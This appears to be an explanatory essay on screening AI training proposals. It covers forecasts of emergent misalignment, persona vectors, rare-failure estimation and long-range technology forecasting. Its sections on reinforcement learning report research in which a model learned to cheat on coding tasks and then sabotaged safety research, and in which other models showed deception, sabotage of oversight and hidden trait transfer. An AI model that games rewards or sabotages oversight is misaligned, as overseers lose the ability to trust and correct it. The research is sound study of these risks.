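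The most successful forecaster combines four signals, all available before training:

- how often this failure increased in earlier training runs
- how coherently the dataset teaches this failure, as rated by an AI model that reads another model's report on the data
- the highest such rating for any of the 16 failures, which shows how strongly the data teach misbehaviour in general
- how often the model already shows the failure

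A logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability, was fitted to 2,336 earlier cases. Of the two ratings, it gives almost all the weight to the general one, so data that strongly teach flattery also raise the predicted risk of deception. This fits the idea that training changes a model's whole character.

The 426 test cases all used datasets the forecaster had not seen and models stronger than any in the earlier cases. Each score below is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure increased than to a random case where it didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

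| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Four signals, combined by the regression | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals | 0.785 |
| Inkling, an open model trained on earlier cases | 0.682 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 17 leading models without special training | 0.653 |
| The model about to be trained, forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |

On a test set split evenly between the two outcomes, the regression was right 69.7 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not have the signals, was right 48.8 per cent of the time. The regression's probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by only about five percentage points on average. A screener could use such forecasts to decide which proposals need a closer look, but they miss too many harmful datasets to be the only basis for approval.

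The regression also did better than language models that were given the results of training weaker models on the same data. This suggests that trying a dataset on a small model first could mislead screeners. The small model may show no harmful behaviour when a larger one would, as happened with insecure code.

These scores measure something narrower than the foresight people lacked in 2025, because Chen and colleagues already knew that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour and designed the general rating to capture it. They also listed the 16 failures in advance. For future work, they propose a harder test that would withhold some failures while training the forecaster and check whether it still flags the datasets that cause them.

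### Do the forecasts help developers choose better data?

If a forecaster can tell which datasets are harmful, it might also help developers clean them. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public training dataset that had already passed OpenAI's content filter. They used the forecasts to help an AI classifier find and remove suspicious examples, then trained four models on what was left. On the multiple-choice test, training on the filtered data added less misalignment than training on all of it. Filtering with the classifier alone led to the same amount of added misalignment or more. But deleting the same number of examples at random sometimes worked about as well as using the forecasts.

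The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 in long conversations run by an automated auditor. Misbehaviour rose by 0.09 on the auditor's scale with the forecast-based filter and by 0.13 with no filter, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The forecasts may therefore predict a model's answers to multiple-choice questions better than they predict how it treats its users.

### How far does bad behaviour spread?

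Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, study how much a behaviour taught in one subject spreads to others. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject, such as medicine, and then asked questions about others, such as home repairs. If p is the share of bad answers in the subject of training and q is the share in another subject, then approximately

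Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 98 per cent becomes about 2. The constants α and β depend on the behaviour and the pair of subjects. With made-up values of α = −0.8 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to half of medical questions would give them to 21 per cent of questions about home repairs. If its medical rate rose to 84 per cent, its home-repair rate would rise to 42 per cent.

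For each of 14 pairs of subjects, one such line fitted all five models well, with an R² of at least 0.9. To test whether the line works for a new model, the researchers left out each model in turn and predicted its results from the other four. The median R² was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe answers. On one pair of subjects, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. A screener using the line from those four would have predicted far too much spread for OLMo-3-7B.

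The formula requires p, which researchers can measure only after training, so a screener would have to guess p or get it from a trial run. The screener could then use the formula to identify which other subjects are at risk without testing each one, provided someone had already worked out α and β for those subjects.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that training only the last three layers of the network leads to less spread of unsafe behaviour for the same amount of learning. A screener could therefore make this a condition of approval. Changing the learning rate or the length of training can also reduce the spread, but mostly because the model learns less of the narrow behaviour. Training only the last three layers didn't reduce the spread of flattery, however, and the largest model in the study has only 14 billion parameters.

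### Screening data by its effect inside the model

A person or an AI reading training data can miss what a model will learn from it. Qureshi describes another experiment by Evans's team, in which a model that had learned to like owls wrote sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to like owls too, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers associated with owls and a reader would have found no sign of owls in the rest. The effect was strongest when both models had started as copies of the same model.

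Another approach is to measure how the data affect the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) first have a model answer the same questions twice, once with instructions to show a trait such as sycophancy and once with instructions to avoid it. They average the activations for each set of answers and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a persona vector, v, a direction in the activations that corresponds to the trait.

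To screen a dataset, they take each prompt x and compare the training reply y with the reply y′ that the model would have given by itself. Writing a for the average activations over a reply, they calculate

ΔP = the average over the dataset of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v.

The dot means only movement along v counts. If the training replies average 3.1 on this measure and the model's own replies average 1.1, ΔP is 2.0, and training is likely to strengthen the trait. Subtracting the score of the model's own replies is important because some prompts would produce a high score whatever the reply.

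Datasets with a higher ΔP produced larger changes after training. The method also found examples in real chat data that a language model had failed to flag. Some requests for romantic role-play made the model more sycophantic, and some answers to vague questions made it more likely to make things up. A reviewer looking for flattery or false statements could easily have missed these examples.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar gap between activations and behaviour, but only after training. When 5 per cent of the training data was bad, a signal they call the "toxic persona" was already more active, although the model still scored zero on their misalignment test. The signal could give an early warning during a pilot run. But *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable signature inside the model, so it is too early to treat the absence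 of a signal as proof of safety.

Activations can also help a screener choose test questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) recorded models' activations on each test question before fine-tuning. These activations accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions in how well aligned the models' answers were after fine-tuning.

All these methods require access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI don't give to outsiders who fine-tune their models. Persona vectors also require someone to name a trait first, so a screener with vectors for flattery and malice could still miss a failure that nobody had thought of.

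### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A trained model may pass every test and still fail after release, because users will send it far more prompts than the testers did. Evans gives the example of a chatbot with a billion monthly users, where even a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously misaligned behaviour would affect a lot of them.

If a tester sees no failures on n randomly chosen prompts, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand at that confidence therefore takes about three thousand prompts without a failure, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million.

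Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, reduce the number of prompts needed by also measuring near misses. For each test prompt they estimate the probability p that the model will produce a given harmful output, even if it never actually does. When the output is a particular text, they can calculate p from the probabilities the model gives to each token. The highest p among n prompts tends to follow

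−ln(−ln p) = c + d × ln n,

where the constants c and d come from the test. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful output, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a chance of one in 100,000. The formula then predicts that the most dangerous of a million prompts will have a chance of about one in 800. The researchers tested such forecasts on behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry, and could extrapolate to as many as a thousand times more prompts than they had tested.

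The method assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as the testers. In another experiment that Qureshi describes, Evans's team trained a model on recipes, and only those with fish or seafood contained an undisclosed poison. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. If no test prompt mentions the sea, testers will get no warning from the near misses either.

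Apparent repairs can hide misalignment in the same way. Wang and colleagues removed almost all the measured misalignment from a model by training it on 120 examples of secure code. But Evans's team found that after this kind of corrective training, the misalignment often returned when prompts resembled the data that had caused it. A screener who approves a risky experiment because the researchers can retrain the model afterwards should require tests with such prompts.

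### Large reinforcement-learning runs

Most of this evidence comes from small fine-tuning runs, in which the model imitates a fixed set of replies. Chen and colleagues used only 1,000 examples at a time and did not test reinforcement learning, which companies now use heavily to train their leading models. Before a reinforcement learning run starts, the screener can read the tasks and the grading program but not the answers, because the model writes them during the run.

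Emergent misalignment still occurs with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for giving wrong advice, and it became misaligned. Versions without safety training were affected more, although safety training had made little difference when GPT-4o was trained to imitate bad replies. The researchers suggest that the starting model may matter more in reinforcement learning than in imitation. If so, a forecaster that has learned from imitation runs may give too little weight to the starting model.

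Bad behaviour is usually rewarded by accident, when a model finds a way to get a high score without doing the task. This is called reward hacking. An 80,000 Hours interview describes an experiment in which Anthropic used its standard method to teach a Claude model to code, but included some tasks on which the model could cheat. The model learned to cheat and then became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding. When the researchers used it to help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to cheat on coding problems, but found more deception and sabotage of oversight without broad misalignment. A screener who had predicted the cheating in both experiments would still have needed to predict how broad the misalignment would be in each.

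For the student's fine-tuning proposal, a screener with the right tools can already get a useful probability for each of the 16 failures. For a large reinforcement-learning run, the screener can look for tasks that allow cheating and predict that cheating may lead to worse behaviour, but no tested method gives a reliable probability. Developers may not notice the worse behaviour even after training. Anthropic's researchers used models trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure how dangerous a system could be without safeguards. According to Evans, those models turned out to be somewhat malicious, which the company had not intended and did not notice while using them.

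## How far ahead can technological progress be forecast?

The benefit of refusing a dangerous project depends on how soon another laboratory would get the same result, which could be a month or ten years later. A screener therefore needs to know roughly when an ability is likely to arrive anyway. Popper's argument does not rule out such estimates, because people can predict when an ability will arrive without knowing how anyone will achieve it. The reliability of these predictions depends on the method and on how far ahead they extend.

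### Extending a trend

The simplest method is to plot a technology's past cost or performance, fit a curve and extend it. Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. The doubling time later lengthened to 18 months and then to two years, according to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*. A number that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years, but only 32-fold if it doubles every two years.

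Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any cost that falls exponentially with time:

C(t) = C(0) × e^(−mt)

C(t) is the cost of one unit after t years, and m is the rate of improvement. If m is 0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5 per cent a year and halves in about seven years. The forecaster needs only a record of past costs.

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aircraft, proposed that cost depends on experience instead of time:

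C = B × x^(−w)

Here x is the total number of units made so far, B is the cost of the first one, and w measures how fast manufacturers learn. If w is 0.32, the cost falls by 20 per cent each time the total doubles. To forecast the cost in a particular year, someone must also predict how many units will have been made by then.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasting to test six such laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with records of 10 to 39 years. Hindcasting means fitting a law only to data from before some past date, then comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law came close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but predicted so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts supported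 only by a close fit to old data.

Wright's law and Moore's law forecast almost equally well because, in almost every case, total production also grew roughly exponentially. If total production x grows as e^(gt), Wright's formula becomes a constant times e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond and colleagues (2017) confirmed that Wright's law is only slightly better. They also found that the two laws usually err in the same direction, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

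Whether limiting production would slow a technology down depends on which law holds. It would delay progress under Wright's law but not under Moore's law, in which progress depends only on the date. The data cannot be used to tell which law is right, because Nagy and colleagues had hardly any technologies whose annual production fell significantly. In AI, the scaling laws for training loss are closer to Wright's law, since their inputs are data and model size rather than time.

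### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly such forecasts deteriorate. In their version of Moore's law, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Suppose that a forecaster estimates the steady amount from the last n yearly changes and that the shocks have a standard deviation of K. The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is then proportional to

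K² × (τ + τ²/n).

The τ term comes from future shocks, which no forecaster can avoid. The τ²/n term comes from error in estimating the trend, which grows with every year of extrapolation but shrinks with a longer record. With five yearly changes to learn from, the bracket is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead. The typical error grows with the square root of the bracket, so it is about nine times as large at 20 years as at one year. With 33 yearly changes, it is between five and six times as large.

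Farmer and Lafond compared the formula with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors were larger than the simple version predicts, because a shock in one year tends to continue into the next. Once the researchers allowed for this, the formula predicted almost exactly how the errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. A forecaster can therefore give a realistic estimate of how uncertain a trend is.

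Forecasts can still be very uncertain, even with decades of steady data. Solar panels had become about 10 per cent cheaper each year since 1980 and cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Farmer and Lafond's figures imply a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95 per cent range from about 2 cents to a little over a dollar, which is more than fiftyfold. They put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 per cent.

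The test also made trends look more reliable than they would be in practice. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They chose with the whole record available, whereas somebody choosing in 1960 would not have known which technologies to leave out. For several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

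Trend forecasts can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. In the hindcasts, progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than forecast. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a 2021 test by Jing Meng and colleagues in which forecasts from experts and from both laws all tended to underestimate how fast the costs of six energy technologies would fall. A forecaster can't fix these errors with a standard correction, because their direction changes from one set of technologies to another.

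Both laws need a series of past values, which does not exist until somebody has made the product. Forecasters can use them to predict the price of solar power in 2030, but could not have used them to predict when the solar cell would be invented. A screener who fears an ability that no system has yet shown has to use another method or find a measurable quantity that leads up to that ability.

### Asking experts

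The Delphi method was an attempt to get better answers from panels of experts. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces its development to the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in the 1950s and 1960s. The experts fill in a questionnaire, for example about the year a device will be in use. They then see a summary of the answers and answer again. Because the experts don't meet, a senior or talkative member has less chance to sway the others. The method produces a median date and a range.

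Japan has run large Delphi surveys of science and technology since the early 1970s, so it has an unusually long record of how the method works. Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* examined how answers changed when the panel was asked the same questions again. The median date moved for about a fifth of the topics, usually to two or three years later, and the range of answers narrowed to around five years for about half of the topics. Between rounds, the panelists had learned only what the others thought. This kind of convergence can remove careless answers, but it can also make a panel too confident in a wrong date.

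*Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports what had happened, about 20 years later, to the topics in the first five Japanese surveys.

| Survey and year of assessment | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Topics that the panel expected soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| Second, 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 32% |
| Third, 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% |
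| Fourth, 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% |
| Fifth, 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% |

The later surveys were harder, so the falling percentages in the first column are not good evidence that foresight declined. The last column shows that the organisers had almost stopped asking about things the panel expected soon. They also asked more often about how widely people would use a technology, which depends on social conditions and is hard to judge as true or false. And because the surveys looked 30 years ahead, a topic that the panel expected in year 25 counts as unrealised in year 20 even if the predicted date is right. The table therefore shows how much of each list came true, but gives little information about whether the experts got the dates right.

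A survey without feedback is cheaper and can reach far more people. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a survey one year earlier, the date was 2060. For the 2023 question about when machines could fully take over every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two 2023 dates should be close, yet they are 69 years apart. Most of the respondents know a great deal about AI, but they can't have had a settled view of the date if a change of wording moved it that far.

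### Forecasters who keep score

The psychologist Philip Tetlock treated forecasting as a skill that people can practise and measure. In his tournaments, forecasters give probabilities for precisely worded questions and receive a score when the answer is known. This is often the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters can't expect to improve theirs by stating a probability they don't believe. Tetlock calls the people who do best over many questions superforecasters.

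Forecasting platforms open the same exercise to the public. Metaculus collects probabilities from anyone who signs up and publishes a combined forecast, which changes as people update their answers. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and the price serves as the probability. A screening body could get a forecast from either within days if it can state the question precisely and is willing to publish it. The need to publish the question may rule out a public platform for a dangerous research proposal.

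These methods have a good short-term record, but most questions in Tetlock's best-known tournament, the Good Judgment Project, closed within one to six months. In his earlier project on experts' political judgement, accuracy fell towards chance on questions three to five years ahead. Muehlhauser (2019) checked the scores in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found a smaller drop than he had assumed from how people cite the result.

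Some of that project's questions had much longer deadlines. In *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that nobody could fully check until 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, but AI does not change that way.

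### Marking old predictions

Researchers can check old forecasts rather than wait 20 years to check today's. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, did this for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which chose 17 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Her team extracted 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and could determine the outcomes of 435. They counted a forecast as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30 per cent of the predicted interval, so an event predicted for ten years ahead could occur up to three years early or late. By that standard, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35 per cent) succeeded.

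| | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| **By method** | | |
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Extending trends described in words | 37 | 41% |
| Computer or economic models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |
| **By horizon** | | |
| 10 years | 47 | 34% |
| 11 to 20 years | 128 | 33% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% |

(The table leaves out 15 forecasts made by methods with fewer than ten cases each.)

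The success rate hardly changes with the horizon, but the allowance for error grows with it. A 30-year forecast could be nine years out and still count as a success. The figures therefore don't show that distant events are as easy to date as near ones, and they don't necessarily contradict Farmer and Lafond's formula. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier analysis by members of the same team, did find that forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate.

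Expert opinion scores very poorly in the table, but almost all of it comes from one document, a 1964 RAND report based on an early Delphi study. Many of the report's statements were vague, and some described things that already existed. For example, it predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but American troops had been using one, the bazooka, since 1942. Mullins's comparison includes so few documents for each method that it can't distinguish a bad method from a bad report. The three documents that extended numerical trends had success rates of 68, 43 and 20 per cent, a wider spread than that between methods.

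Fye and colleagues found that experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, but numerical methods better predicted the timing. A screener could therefore ask experts whether a dangerous ability is achievable, then look for a trend to estimate the date.

Other researchers have reported very different success rates. Albright, in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Judges rated fewer than half as good forecasts that came true by 2000, but about 80 per cent of those on computers and communications met that standard. Kott and Perconti, in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), rated the accuracy of 1990s forecasts of the weapons armies would have by 2020 as quite high. In *How accurate is forecasting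 of military technologies?* (2025), they put the accuracy of military technology forecasts at 76 per cent or better, depending on the definition. By contrast, Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, gave the physicist and popular writer Michio Kaku a success rate of 3 per cent, and found that other well-known futurists had made too few clear predictions to rate.

Some of this variation must reflect real differences in predictability. Armies take decades to develop a weapon, so a well-informed author in 1995 could have seen many of the weapons of 2020 already in development. But a hit rate also depends on how bold the predictions were and how leniently they were judged. Someone who predicts only that computers will get faster can be right every time. A screener therefore can't use these figures to decide how much to trust a new forecast unless it is about as difficult as the old ones.

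### Is long-range accuracy simply untested?

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study to find out whether forecasts ten or more years ahead can be trusted at all. He concluded that he could learn little about this from the study or from anything else he had found.

Part of his case is that some old forecasts are worded too vaguely to mark. Nobody can mark a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, because a chess computer might or might not qualify. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is easy to mark, and it was about 10 parts too high. Most old forecasts also came without probabilities, which makes a forecaster's record hard to judge. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is an excellent result if they claimed 50 per cent confidence but a poor one if they claimed 90.

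Muehlhauser also points out that hardly anyone compared the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as extending the previous trend or asking ordinary educated people. Mullins compared each method with random guessing, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by how she defined a guess. The forecasters also often had little reason to try hard, since nobody had arranged to check their work.

Muehlhauser is right about predictions of events, such as the arrival of a new kind of machine. His objections are much weaker against the work on cost trends. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts are precisely stated, anyone can check them against the records, and each has a range whose reliability the researchers tested. But only a minority of the technologies had records long enough to test a forecast 20 years ahead. So the evidence supports long-range forecasts of steadily changing quantities, with very wide ranges,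 and has almost no bearing on when breakthroughs will happen.

Forecasters can make themselves more accountable than those of 1964 did, and *Predictions scorecard* (Brooks, 2019) shows one way. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, some reaching as far as 2050. He has promised to leave the original text unchanged and score it every New Year's Day for 32 years. The weakness of this method is that he scores his own predictions.

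### What AI forecasters got wrong

AI is a hard test for all these methods, because it has moved quickly and in a field where many people had published forecasts.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament for superforecasters and specialists, and in 2025 it checked the questions that had come due. AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The specialists had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Both groups had also underestimated AI's scores on three standard tests. But they had been too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

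The superforecasters usually start from how often things have changed in the past and adjust cautiously. That works well for questions about elections and borders, but it probably hurt them here, because the past rate of progress in AI was a poor guide to the next three years. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the same institute said that recent test results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

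Some forecasts predicted faster progress than actually occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small research group called the AI Futures Project, predicted that by the middle of that year AI agents would solve 85 per cent of the real programming tasks in a test called SWE-bench Verified. In early August, the leading companies were reporting scores of about 75 per cent. When the group reviewed its predictions for 2025, it estimated that progress in the areas it could measure had been very roughly 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario.

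The scenario's most important date is March 2027, when an AI programs better than the best people. As of October 2026, that date looks too early. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", but Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also expected progress too soon. He said in March 2025 that AI could be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Anthropic's own *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) reports that fourteen months after his forecast, Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code the company adopted, and probably few companies use AI more heavily. He was right about the direction, and anyone who had dismissed his forecast as sales exaggeration would have been further from the truth.

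At least one simple trend gave a very accurate forecast. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single capabilities index, and using data up to December 2025 it estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025. Adding 13 months of growth at that rate gives about 166 for September 2026, and Epoch's figure for GPT-6 Astra, released that month, was 167. But the index, like training loss, is easier to predict than the abilities a screener cares about, and nobody can tell from a score of 167 whether a system can break into a hospital's computers.

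### Nineteen hours or ninety?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a measure closer to practical ability. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. It also found that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

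To extrapolate for a year, divide 365 by the doubling time to get the number of doublings:

320 × 2^(365/89) ≈ 5,500 minutes, or about 90 hours

320 × 2^(365/196) ≈ 1,160 minutes, or about 19 hours

The two forecasts start from the same figure and use the same organisation's data, but after one year they differ by a factor of almost five. Under the lower forecast of 19 hours, an AI agent could do half of the jobs that take a person two or three working days, while under the higher forecast of 90 hours it could do half of those that take more than two weeks.

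Farmer and Lafond's work gives some reason to prefer the slower rate. For the technologies they studied, forecasts improved with longer records, as one would expect if the underlying rate is stable. In AI the rate may not be stable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. METR then reported a doubling time of about seven months for the whole record, which implied that the best model a year later would have a horizon of a little over three hours. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours.

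The same figure also fits poorly with the slower forecast from January. At 196 days per doubling, a horizon of 320 minutes would take more than seven months to reach 12 hours. Several groups now prefer a rate between the two. The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update uses a doubling time of four to four and a half months, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimates 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires an 80 per cent success rate. With a doubling time of four months, the one-year forecast would be about 43 hours.

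But later measurements can't show which of the original forecasts was right, because METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and both forecasts are above that. In May 2026 METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", which is compatible with both 19 and 90 hours. It described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. The starting point of 320 minutes is also uncertain, because METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. To tell 19 hours from 90, METR would need many tasks that take skilled people a week or more, and would have to pay people to do them.

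Other benchmarks have become less useful for different reasons. OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests, which reject correct solutions. A forecast of scores on that benchmark was therefore partly a forecast about its errors. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. A score that high leaves almost no room to measure further progress.

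Screeners can still use these forecasts, despite their wide range. If a project would be dangerous only once agents can work alone for a 40-hour week, it is risky to approve it on the assumption that such agents are years away. The slow trend reaches 40 hours about a year and a half after the January figure, and the fast trend reaches it in less than nine months. Both dates fall within the life of an ordinary research grant.

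### Dates for general AI

The forecasts that attract most attention are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can do. In July 2026 the combined forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave an 80 per cent chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

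Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and they predict different things. The institute's definition requires a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus's definition of a general system includes passing a two-hour conversation test against expert judges and assembling a complicated model car from written instructions. Its weaker question includes learning to play the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A company could build an AI that transforms cyberattacks or biological research without teaching it to assemble a model car or play that game.

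The Metaculus forecast has also changed. According to 80,000 Hours, at the end of 2024 forecasters there gave a 50 per cent chance of a general system by 2031. By July 2026 the expected date had moved more than a year later, during a period in which the institute thought its experts were underestimating progress. Perhaps the forecasters noticed that robotics was lagging behind. A screener should not approve or refuse a proposal because of a date like 2032 or 2050. It is more useful to ask when a system will be able to do the specific thing that would make the proposal dangerous, and to ask again every few months.

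## How can the consequences of a technology be anticipated?

Even someone who knew exactly when an ability would arrive would still have to work out how people would use it. Thomas Edison built a working phonograph in 1877, and in a magazine article the next year he listed ten uses for it, with dictating letters first and reproducing music fourth. The North American Phonograph Company, founded in 1888, leased the machines to offices for dictation and went bankrupt in 1894, while coin-operated phonographs that played music attracted plenty of customers. Edison had foreseen the use that became popular, but an investor who followed the order of his list would have chosen dictation over music.

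When a technology arrives depends mostly on the people building it and the problems they have to solve, but its effects depend on customers, rivals, criminals and lawmakers, most of whom have not yet heard of it. These groups also react to each other, as criminals and software companies would if the student's method turned out to be good at finding security holes.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city council could easily have kept cars off most of its streets, but councillors had not yet seen what cars would do to a city. By 1970 they could see the pollution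 and the deaths, but many people had bought homes that they could reach only by car.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve this, so he advised people to choose options whose errors show up quickly and cost little to correct. For example, an electricity company that is unsure of future demand can build small power stations one after another instead of a large one that takes ten years. If demand stops growing, the company can cancel the next small station.

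This differs from the strictest version of the precautionary principle, under which developers must prove that an innovation will do no harm before anyone may use it. Nobody can prove that about a new research method, so a screener who applied the rule would refuse everything. Under the milder version in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Collingridge's advice would let the student's project start in a form the university could still stop. The student could offer the model only through a monitored service for a few months and see what users ask it to do.

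The monitored period is useful only if it ends before others release something similar. Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that open-weight systems reliably trail the leading closed ones by about six months. If that continues, a company that introduces a new ability through a monitored service has about that long to learn from misuse before anyone can download a comparable model.

Collingridge's advice fails when the first mistake is permanent, as it may be when someone publishes a dangerous method. But screeners can still use it to ask whether a result's release could be undone. They can usually answer that, even when they don't know what others will do with the result.

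### Warnings that people ignored

Experts warned early about the harmful effects of some technologies. In 1925, soon after American companies began adding lead to petrol, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that it would slowly poison the public, and that nearly every car would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s and did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless dosing would breed resistant bacteria.

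In these cases, lack of information was much less of a problem than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. Companies profited from lead and asbestos while other people bore most of the harm. A screener's correct forecast may therefore change nothing unless someone has the authority and motive to act on it.

A technology can also be controlled after it is in wide use. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, even though whole industries used the gases by then. The change was expensive but not prohibitive, because companies could develop substitutes.

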